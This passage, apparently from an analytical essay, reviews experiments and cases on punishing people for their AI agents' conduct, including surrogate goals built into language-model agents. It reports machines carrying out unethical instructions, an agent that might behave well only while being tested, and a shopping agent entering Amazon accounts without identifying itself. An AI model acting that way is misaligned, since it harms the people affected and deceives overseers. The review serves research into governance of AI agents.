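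That person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to 40 units of ten cents each, at no cost to themselves. Before learning what had happened, they entered an amount for each of four cases: success or failure, with or without delegation. After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the amount. The average amounts after a failure were as follows.

| Type of delegate | Pay change if own answer failed | Pay change if delegate's answer failed | Difference | *p*-value |
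|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

All four averages are positive. People on average rewarded those whose decisions had cost them money, so escaping punishment here mostly means getting a larger reward. Those who delegated to the algorithm received an extra 44 cents after a failure.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people. Their data support this only weakly. The effect of delegating was statistically significant for the algorithm but not for human delegates, and Feier and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two effects differ. The difference, estimated from their *p*-values, is about 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one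 time in five if the two effects were equal. The effect for the algorithm is also small, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Nobody in this experiment cheated, either. A delegate failed by getting a puzzle wrong, and the person who delegated gained nothing from the failure. This is more like Ben's agent misreading a stock list than like it keeping a deposit, and leniency towards honest mistakes barely weakens deterrence. The Zurich experiment is a better guide to how people treat someone who profits from a delegate's unfairness, even though the delegate there was human.

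### Following a machine's advice

A person who takes advice from an AI system still makes the decision, so he knows what he is choosing and could refuse, whereas someone who delegates may learn of a decision only after it has taken effect. Courts have already fined lawyers between 1,000 and 15,000 dollars for relying on AI advice (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*), though lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file.

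In their own experiment, decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice recommending one of the options, written either by a person or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the decision-makers. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. A hundred points were worth four pounds.

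The evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice, 4.35 if a person had recommended the selfish choice, and 4.33 if GPT-4 had. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment somewhat, and its source made almost no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a gap between the two sources of more than about a third of a point, which makes this result much more precise than the German one.

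The evaluators did see people who made selfish choices after selfish advice as slightly more responsible when the adviser was GPT-4 rather than a human. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), the average was 35.7 with GPT-4 and 37.8 with a human adviser. Leib and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and suggest that the gap may be too small to change what people will pay to punish. The evaluators also could not punish the adviser, which may have made them less attentive to whether it was a human or an AI.

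Ben has delegated if his agent closes deals by itself. If it waits for him to approve each deal, it is closer to an adviser, and people may not show him whatever extra leniency they show those who delegate to machines. But the two experiments also differ in the kind of harm and in what punishing cost, so comparing them can't show that an approval step would make people harsher.

The penalties in the advice experiment were too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. The selfish choice gained the decision-maker 40 points. After selfish advice from GPT-4, evaluators took about 13 points from those who followed it and nearly 7 from those who chose generously anyway, so the selfish choice added only about 6 points to the penalty. In the Zurich experiment, the receivers' punishment roughly cancelled the gain. A dictator who chose the unfair split himself gained 4 points but lost 4.27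 to punishment instead of 0.19.

### Blame for the agent, its user and its developer

None of these experiments let people choose between punishing a machine, its user and its developer. The closest recent evidence is about blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose to hack, average blame was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Ben told his agent to sell at a profit, so he is more like the user who asked for money, and people might still blame him a fair amount.

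A later study added to the story a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants' blame of the AI hardly changed, but they blamed the user who had only asked for money significantly less, even though the new story also had that user leave the AI unsupervised. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, similarly lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so blaming one more did not require them to blame another less. Ben might therefore get a milder response if Ana's complaint also named the company that built his agent, whether or not that company had done anything to excuse him.

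Someone who acts through a machine would probably fare worse if people thought of him as its owner. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025) reports an experiment with 179 Americans. Some of them read about an attack on an elderly neighbour with dementia who had entered someone's gated backyard. When the attacker was a robot, they blamed its owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When it was a security guard, they blamed the guard more than his employer, by 1.6 points.

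The wording of a complaint may affect which comparison people make. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that describing an AI as an agent leads people to hold the company that made it less responsible for its mistakes. If this also holds for users, people would sympathize with Ben more if a marketplace wrote "Ben's agent kept the deposit" than if it wrote "Ben's software kept the deposit". But all of this evidence comes from ratings of invented stories, and participants gave up nothing to make those ratings. In the advice experiment, a small difference in stated responsibility did not change how much people punished.

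### Punishing the AI itself

People who blame Ben less may want to punish his agent instead. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on this wish and finds very little. It describes work by Lima and colleagues, whose participants said they wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm. The participants also doubted that punishment would deter the systems or work as retribution, and they were largely unwilling to let AI systems have assets or independence. This is a problem for proposals to give agents their own funds, because the public may want to penalise an agent but not let it own anything that a penalty could take away.

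People don't always act on their considered opinions. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, which Ungless and colleagues also describe, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. If the program had been playing on behalf of a person, this punishment would have cost that person money.

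Anger at a machine can also hurt people who had no part in the original harm. Feier and colleagues recount that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to harm from AI leaves victims feeling that nobody has dealt with the wrongdoer. They draw on Mulligan's argument that victims can't choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone else, such as the developer. Nobody has yet established whether people regard deleting an AI system or taking away its virtual assets as punishment.

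### Whether leniency leads to more wrongdoing

Bartling and Fischbacher measured how dictators responded to the chance to shift blame. The share who delegated to the second player was 17 per cent when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent when they could. Delegating earned dictators an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When people played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

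When punishment was available, however, groups ended up with the fair split about as often whether or not the dictator could delegate (61 per cent if he could, 63 per cent if he could not). This is probably because the second player had money to lose, and receivers took it from him if he chose unfairly.

In the version with the die, 33 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split themselves and 39 per cent delegated. The die had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split, so only about 51 per cent of groups would end up with the fair one. This suggests that sparing the delegator does more harm when punishment cannot deter the delegate, as with a die. But there were only 32 groups in the version without delegation and 33 in the version with the die, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

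The German participants did not take advantage of the leniency towards machines. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person, which was not a significant difference. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had got many puzzles wrong. They chose only once, without knowing how others would react, so a seller who deals every day and sees which excuses work might behave differently.

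*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* gives another reason to doubt that people hand decisions to AI mainly to avoid blame. Someone who wants to shift blame onto an AI needs other people to know that the AI made the decision. Participants in the study could let a language model play economic games for them, and they delegated slightly fewer of their yes-or-no decisions about trusting another player when their delegation was transparent to others (51 per cent) than when it was not (55 per cent).

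People may still use machines to do things they would not openly order. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people cheated more through a machine when they did not have to tell it precisely what to do. Ben's instruction to sell at a profit is similarly vague. Human agents offer some protection against this because they may refuse. Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, and that prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

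No machine in the punishment experiments could change its behaviour in response to a penalty. The algorithm that solved puzzles made a fixed share of errors, regardless of how people treated those who relied on it. To test whether sparing principals leads agents to cheat more, researchers would need an agent that predicts how people will treat its principal and acts on that prediction, and whose earnings belong to a person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment that came close to meeting the earnings requirement, since in one condition the AI agent's earnings could affect another participant.

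## Experiments with language-model agents on threats and sanctions

Researchers have tested agents that act for a fictional person and weigh what a threat would do to that person. The tests concern surrogate goals, which designers add to an agent so that threats can target something its principal doesn't care about. If surrogate goals work, Ana's agent could deter Ben's selling agent without harming Ben, even if that agent is otherwise fully loyal to him.

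### How a surrogate goal works

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suits Ben's business. A rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on adverts attacking Ben unless his agent stops selling in the local market. Ben has told his agent to treat the rival burning 100 dollars of its own money as exactly as bad as the adverts. The rival can therefore threaten to burn the money instead. It loses nothing by switching, because both threats cost 100 dollars to carry out and are equally likely to make the agent withdraw. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Ben is no worse off.

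Suppose withdrawing would cost Ben 200 dollars, the adverts would cost him 300, and his agent withdraws 60 per cent of the time. If the rival always carries out its threat after a refusal, Ben loses an average of 240 dollars when the threat is adverts and 120 when it is burnt money. The surrogate goal removes the damage from failed threats, but his agent still gives in as often as before, and Ben loses 200 dollars each time.

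Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The term comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the added goal as "meaningless" and as a honeypot for threats. Baumann was mainly worried about extortion and escalating conflicts that could end in suffering on a very large scale.

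Ben could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would hurt the rival, which might respond with a commitment of its own. He could also pay the rival to leave him alone, but he would have to estimate how likely it was to threaten him. A surrogate goal avoids both problems, but a rival with no preference between the two threats may still choose the adverts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest countering this by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, although a rival that has never heard of surrogate goals will then run the adverts more often.

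### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have behaved without it.

It is usually hard to compare two situations because nobody knows how the people in them would behave. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Someone choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them five dollars can't tell which is better without predicting how they would play.

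*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs a replacement for the game of Chicken that doesn't require a prediction. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Outcome | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
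| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they therefore play both games the same way, the replacement leaves neither worse off, no matter who would have swerved.

The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally choose, which is to concede and receive nothing while the first player gets 8. In the replacement, the players' choices are only signals that determine what they do in the real game. If the first signals "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 in compensation, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both signal "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve the rest of the time, for an average of −2 each. Both players must bind themselves to these rules beforehand.

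An improvement of this kind can still leave someone badly off, as the −2 shows. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another version, renegotiation, in which the parties' programs switch to a better outcome whenever their default choices would produce a wasteful one. Suppose Ana's agent is about to delete Ben's customer list, which would cost him 150 dollars and bring her nothing. The two agents could agree that Ben pays her 100 dollars on top of the returned deposit. Both principals prefer this to the deletion, but a strict ban would forbid it because the 100 dollars is a penalty. Surrogate goals are more useful under a ban because the act that replaces the penalty does Ben no harm.

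### Building surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people checked twice. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

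The model had to decide whether its user, the target of the threat, should give in. Its instructions were to work only for the user, to ignore threats that would not harm the user, and to give in to highly effective threats. In early trials, some models had never given in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models had often given in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The behaviour that the surrogate goal had to reproduce therefore came partly from these instructions.

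The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of which threats count.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three steps.** One request to the model asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a separate request rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third request asks for a decision, without mentioning surrogate goals.
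- **Three steps with a trained translator.** The method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

The third request in the three-step method never reveals that the threat was harmless, because a model with that information may be less likely to give in. The simple prompt has to overcome the model's other instructions, which are to ignore harmless threats.

### How close the responses were

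Let *p*₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat in a scenario, and *p*ₛ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of (*p*ₛ − *p*₀)² over all scenarios. An error of 0.001 means a gap of about three percentage points.

The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses. Chance differences between samples make the raw error too large, so the researchers subtracted the estimated variance of each sample average. For example, if a model gives in to 12 of 20 ordinary threats and 10 of 20 surrogate threats, the raw squared gap is 0.01. The correction is 0.6 × 0.4/19 + 0.5 × 0.5/19, or about 0.026, so the estimate is −0.016. A true squared gap can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average, and averaging over many scenarios reduces the noise.

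Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The ranking was the same across the language models, but the evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5, which refused so many rewriting requests that the three-step method produced valid results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal changed behaviour where it should not. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, such as a fire or an art installation. The table's middle column gives the approximate change in how often models chose to save the money.

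| Method | Change when there was no threat | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | More than 10% | Poor |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% | Poor |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% | Best |
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model | Close second |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made models more willing to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did badly on ordinary threats and gave inconsistent results on pointless ones. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 did as well as before on these tests, and the other methods had little or no effect on scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step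 method overall, mainly because its side effects are small.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models are older. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were all available by then. A current model would probably have less trouble rewriting a threat. It might also be better at noticing that a threat is harmless, which could make it easier for the model either to follow a simple instruction or to find reasons not to.

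The experiments tested only half of the idea, because the threats were written texts and no opposing agent chose between them. The results therefore can't show whether a real rival would switch to burning money. The target could also only give in or refuse. If Ben's agent could respond to negative adverts with positive ones, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract through each kind of threat.

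### Using a surrogate goal to punish

Suppose that whenever the marketplace catches Ben's agent keeping a 100-dollar deposit, it makes Ben return the money and gives the agent a black mark. Buyers never see the mark, so Ben loses no sales, but his agent has a surrogate goal that makes it treat each mark as a 100-dollar loss to him. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the agent expects keeping the deposit to cost 0.5 × (100 + 100), or 100 dollars, which is just enough to deter it. Ben loses nothing beyond restitution, so all four versions of the ban would allow the mark.

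Wrongful penalties would also do less damage if they were black marks instead of fines, because a mistaken black mark doesn't directly take money from an honest principal.

That saving is the reason Ben might want a surrogate goal when penalties are legal. Under a strict ban that everyone obeys, he has no fines to avoid, so the goal saves him nothing. A selfish principal would then leave the goal out, because it also stops his agent from keeping deposits, which would otherwise earn him an expected 50 dollars each time if restitution were the only consequence.

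Someone else would therefore have to require Ben to install the surrogate goal or give him a reason to. A marketplace could admit only agents that have the goal. Ben might accept this if only buyers there were willing to pay deposits. Honest sellers would gain the most, since the goal has little downside for them and would show buyers that their agents have a reason to deliver. Ben would also have a reason to install the goal if some AI systems ignored the ban, or if people could still fine him after a report.

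A marketplace that can verify that agents have a surrogate goal of avoiding black marks can presumably also verify that they have a goal of delivering what they sell. Requiring the delivery goal directly needs no detection or black marks, which is a good reason to prefer it for wrongs as easy to describe as keeping a deposit. A surrogate goal is more flexible, because the marketplace can attach marks to new kinds of misconduct without retraining every agent, and can give more marks for worse offences. It could also serve as a second safeguard, since Köbis and colleagues found that task-specific prohibitions usually don't eliminate cheating by machines.

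A surrogate penalty also gives Ben no reason to supervise his agent, whereas a fine would. The ban would still need another way to make principals careful, such as requiring them to compensate the victim.

### Extortion and justified penalties

Baumann's proposal was meant for threats that nobody ought to make. Ben doesn't want his agent to respond to these threats more strongly than before, because he loses something each time it gives in. But the designer may want the agent to respond to a penalty for theft strongly enough that it never steals.

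An agent that responds strongly to justified penalties can also give in to unjustified ones, just as an agent protecting its own fund can. Suppose Ben's agent has delivered the machine, and a dishonest buyer's agent demands 50 dollars and threatens to file a false complaint. If the complaint has a 60 per cent chance of producing a black mark, Ben's agent values the expected loss at 60 dollars. It will therefore pay 50 dollars of Ben's real money to avoid a mark that would not have harmed him. A strict ban on penalties would not forbid the threatened complaint, because the complaint harms nobody. By requiring surrogate goals, the marketplace could expose Ben to extortion that would otherwise have failed.

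The marketplace could reduce this risk by hearing evidence before it issues a mark. Designers could also change the detection step so that the agent responds only to penalties for something it has done. This is harder than recognising a threat to burn money, and the 2026 study didn't test it. Many disputes between agents will involve honest disagreement about whether there was a breach.

The cost of a threat also affects how many are made. In the original example, burning money costs the rival as much as running adverts, which keeps the number of threats about the same. But a false complaint may cost almost nothing. If a blackmailer would have to spend 100 dollars to carry out real penalties but only one dollar on black marks, it can afford to threaten far more sellers. The marketplace could charge a fee for each complaint and refund it if the complaint succeeds, but this would put off some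 honest buyers.

### Whether a threatener would believe it

A surrogate goal is useful only if other agents believe it works. Ben has an incentive to announce one and then instruct his agent to ignore it. The three-step method is especially easy to undo, because anyone who controls the code can delete the first two steps. The marketplace or the company that runs the language model would therefore be a better host for those steps than Ben's own server.

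A marketplace could also test agents with invented disputes, much as the researchers did. If an agent gives in to 60 per cent of ordinary threats and 40 per cent of surrogate ones, 20 samples of each in a single scenario may not reveal the gap, because its standard error is about 15 percentage points. Over 100 independent scenarios, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, which is small enough to reveal it. But an agent that recognised the tests could behave well only while being tested, and Ben could replace the agent afterwards.

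*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Payments and file transfers leave a record, so this approach would suit them. It is harder to verify that an agent had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, because the record of a single dispute contains only one decision.

Even an honest principal may set the surrogate goal wrongly. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as one of the main obstacles, since neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the other finds each threat. Suppose 100 dollars' worth of adverts against Ben would also win his rival 30 dollars' worth of customers. The adverts would then cost the rival only 70 dollars overall, so it would prefer them to burning 100 dollars. If the adverts instead did 50 dollars' worth of damage to the rival's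 reputation, they would cost it 150 dollars overall, and burning 100 would be cheaper. A rival that would never have risked 150 dollars on adverts might then threaten to burn 100.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models uncertainty about costs such as damage to reputation and the reactions of third parties. The principal wants threats to move to the surrogate goal without making it more attractive to threaten him. He could draw more threats to the surrogate goal by having his agent give in to them more often, but he would then give more to people who threaten him. A marketplace with fixed penalties avoids part of this problem because it doesn't choose its threats for profit.

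### Whether sanctions change how language models behave

A surrogate goal copies an agent's response to ordinary penalties, so it can't deter an agent that doesn't respond to them. Experiments on whether agents respond to penalties mostly use public goods games, in which each player decides how much of an allowance to put into a common fund that the experimenter enlarges and shares equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing. Researchers have found that people often contribute more when they can pay to punish those who hold back.

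Vallinder and Hughes (2024) conducted an early study of cooperation among language models. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), repeated interaction combined with selection between generations of agents led to various social norms in that study.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then studied costly sanctions directly. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, each agent received another 20 tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or to remove three from that member.

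The threat of punishment should easily deter an agent that maximises its tokens. If all seven agents are in the same group, one that keeps its 20 tokens receives about 4.6 fewer (20 × 1.6/7) from the common fund, so it gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
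|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama, the most cooperative model, almost never punished anyone. GPT-4o used only rewards. The models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less on average than the others, and the o1 models often contributed little or nothing.

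These figures can't show whether punishment deterred any of the agents, because the agents chose their own groups. A model that joined the group with sanctions might already have been inclined to cooperate, and might have contributed just as much without them. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the finding about reasoning may not hold for later models.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) allows a better comparison because it includes the game both with and without punishment. Adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. The 32-billion-parameter version did direct its punishments at those who contributed little, so poor targeting can't be the whole explanation.

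Another possible explanation is that language models don't adjust to incentives. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve freely downloadable models, partly with a bargaining game in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made it better to reject anything lower. He then presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only the one model trained for reasoning correctly adjusted its cut-off, the lowest offer it would accept. Two models moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear cut-off.

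This is a problem for any deterrence based on *pL* ≥ *g*. An agent that accepts 30 points when it could have 40 may not notice that a 200-dollar penalty has made a 100-dollar theft unprofitable. The success of the reasoning model suggests that more capable agents could be easier to deter, even if they are also quicker to free-ride when nobody punishes them. But this evidence comes from one model, and all twelve models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

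Small details can also affect an agent's behavior more than the incentives do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two choices reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies of this kind currently support only exploratory claims.

### Who punishes in these experiments

Agents can also fail to deter each other because none of them will give something up to punish another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules. In 30 runs across three environments, they never proposed that one agent should give something up to make another worse off. They only proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose. An evolutionary search for better rules did produce a rule for punishment between agents.

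The groups preferred an arrangement like the one in which Ana's agent reports a theft and someone else decides the penalty. That preference may only reflect what the models had read about good rules, since the agents weren't choosing how to treat a real person. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares both approaches in a simulated marketplace. Under one, agents can spend their own resources to punish defectors, and under the other, a central controller imposes penalties that increase with further violations.

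In the public goods games, the agents own the tokens, and no human loses anything when one agent punishes another. The games are therefore closer to tests of an agent with its own funds than of Ben's loyal selling agent. The surrogate-goal study gave the model a user who would bear the loss, but the user was fictional, most of the threats were extortion rather than penalties for a wrong, and nobody carried them out.

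A more direct experiment would give a selling agent a real participant's money and a chance to keep buyers' deposits. The researchers would set the chance of detection and the penalty, so the result would not depend on how well other agents punish theft. In some rounds a detected theft would cost the participant money, and in others it would only add a black mark that the agent had learned to avoid. If surrogate goals work as intended, the agent should steal equally rarely in both kinds of round. The experiment could also include buyers who file false complaints, to measure how much of the participant's money the agent gives away to avoid a mark.

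## Recent cases in which measures against AI agents affected their users

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from disputes in which a company or a person acted against an agent that somebody was using. These cases can show who lost money or access, but not how well the measures deter. They became public because somebody complained, sued or wrote about them, whereas a private warning that worked would probably go unreported. They also have no comparison group, so if people stop using an agent after a company blocks it, nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway.

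### Google and the OpenClaw users

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can read files and run commands on its user's computer. It needs a language model, which some users supplied by connecting it to Antigravity, Google's service for building software with AI agents. They connected it through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account with another company without having the password. According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*, this gave them Google's Gemini models at a subsidised price. In February 2026 Google cut many of these subscribers off. Some were paying for its AI Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month according to *Google Bans OpenClaw Users*, a software vendor's blog post.

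Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that Google acted because a massive increase in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers. He said Google needed a quick way to cut off people who weren't using the product as intended. He accepted that some of them had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, he also said Google had blocked accounts where most of the activity came from outside Antigravity, in many cases more than 90 per cent of it.

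Google may also have had a commercial reason for the restrictions. As VentureBeat points out, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had just joined OpenAI, so the restrictions hurt a tool with ties to Google's main rival. The timing doesn't prove that the rivalry influenced Google, and an overloaded service would be reason enough to act.

Google and some of its users disagree about how much access it removed. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, told VentureBeat that it had cut off only Antigravity, and Mohan said that Gmail, YouTube and Photos still worked. Some users said they had also lost Gemini CLI, a tool for using Google's models from the command line, and others said they had lost their entire Google accounts. One of them posted an email in which Google said it had disabled his account. But PiunikaWeb notes that the email mentioned only a policy violation, not OpenClaw, so he might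 have lost the account for another reason.

The evidence that people lost access to Antigravity is therefore much better than the evidence that they lost access to Gmail. Later summaries add little. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the restrictions disrupted broader Google accounts in some cases. However, that summary is labeled as AI-generated and may be based on the same few posts, so it may not be independent confirmation.

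The appeals process frustrated many users. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person said that a week after losing access, he still had no reply to his appeals or support emails. He said he had only used an editor extension to track how much of his quota was left. Another said support staff spent about a week on his case and then asked for a screen recording of everything he had tried. A third regained access after two weeks and couldn't tell whether writing to support had helped.

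On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring every account it had restricted for using third-party tools. According to PiunikaWeb, this went further than Mohan's earlier promise, which covered only eligible users. A notice in the forum thread described an automated unban for all affected accounts. Google kept the rule and updated its FAQ to list the coding tools OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenCode as prohibited. People who wanted to use Gemini with such tools would have to pay for it through a separate developer interface. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts after any future restrictions.

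Two weeks of a $249.99 monthly plan are worth about $117. Some subscribers say they lost more. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, another forum thread, a subscriber claims that the ban left paid credits unusable and halted work for clients, but gives no figures for the lost work. OpenClaw lost nothing it could value and could still run on another company's model. The pass-through to users was therefore close to 1, as it was when the marketplace suspended Ben's agent.

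Most of these users were less innocent than Ben, because they had chosen to connect OpenClaw. Google's terms, as a user quoted them in the forum thread, give using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example of a violation. But another user doubted that the clause had always been in the terms, and a third said that OpenClaw had switched to his Antigravity login by default, which he noticed only afterwards. A fault-or-consent rule would treat him differently from someone who had read the clause and routed most of their work through the connection anyway. Google's first plan, to readmit people who hadn't known the terms, would have sorted users by fault. Readmitting everyone ignored those differences, but it was much quicker and spared people who couldn't prove that they hadn't known.

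It is also unclear whether the restrictions were protection or a penalty. If Google could reliably recognise requests from OpenClaw, refusing them would have been enough to relieve the overloaded service. Shutting subscribers out of Antigravity altogether also stopped them from using it as Google intended. That may have been the fastest method, but a lockout that continued for two weeks after a user had disconnected OpenClaw would have protected nobody.

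Some behaviour changed after the restrictions. Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026) reports that Steinberger called them "draconian" and said he would probably remove OpenClaw's support for Antigravity. At least one forum user disconnected the agent and appealed, and another moved to a cheaper plan. According to Digital Watch, other developers were moving to forks (modified copies of a program), and some of them may have been trying to avoid the restriction rather than comply with it. Abbott and Sarch expected punishment of an AI system to deter through its developers and users, who are the people who responded here. There is no sign that OpenClaw itself took the risk of a ban into account. Because Google clarified its rule at about the same time, the users who complied might have done so without a penalty.

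### Amazon, Perplexity and the shoppers between them

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise its AI products to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant send an identifying user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

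Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, but delayed the order for a week to allow an appeal. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that by 17 March the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had suspended it. The order therefore had little or no time to affect anyone.

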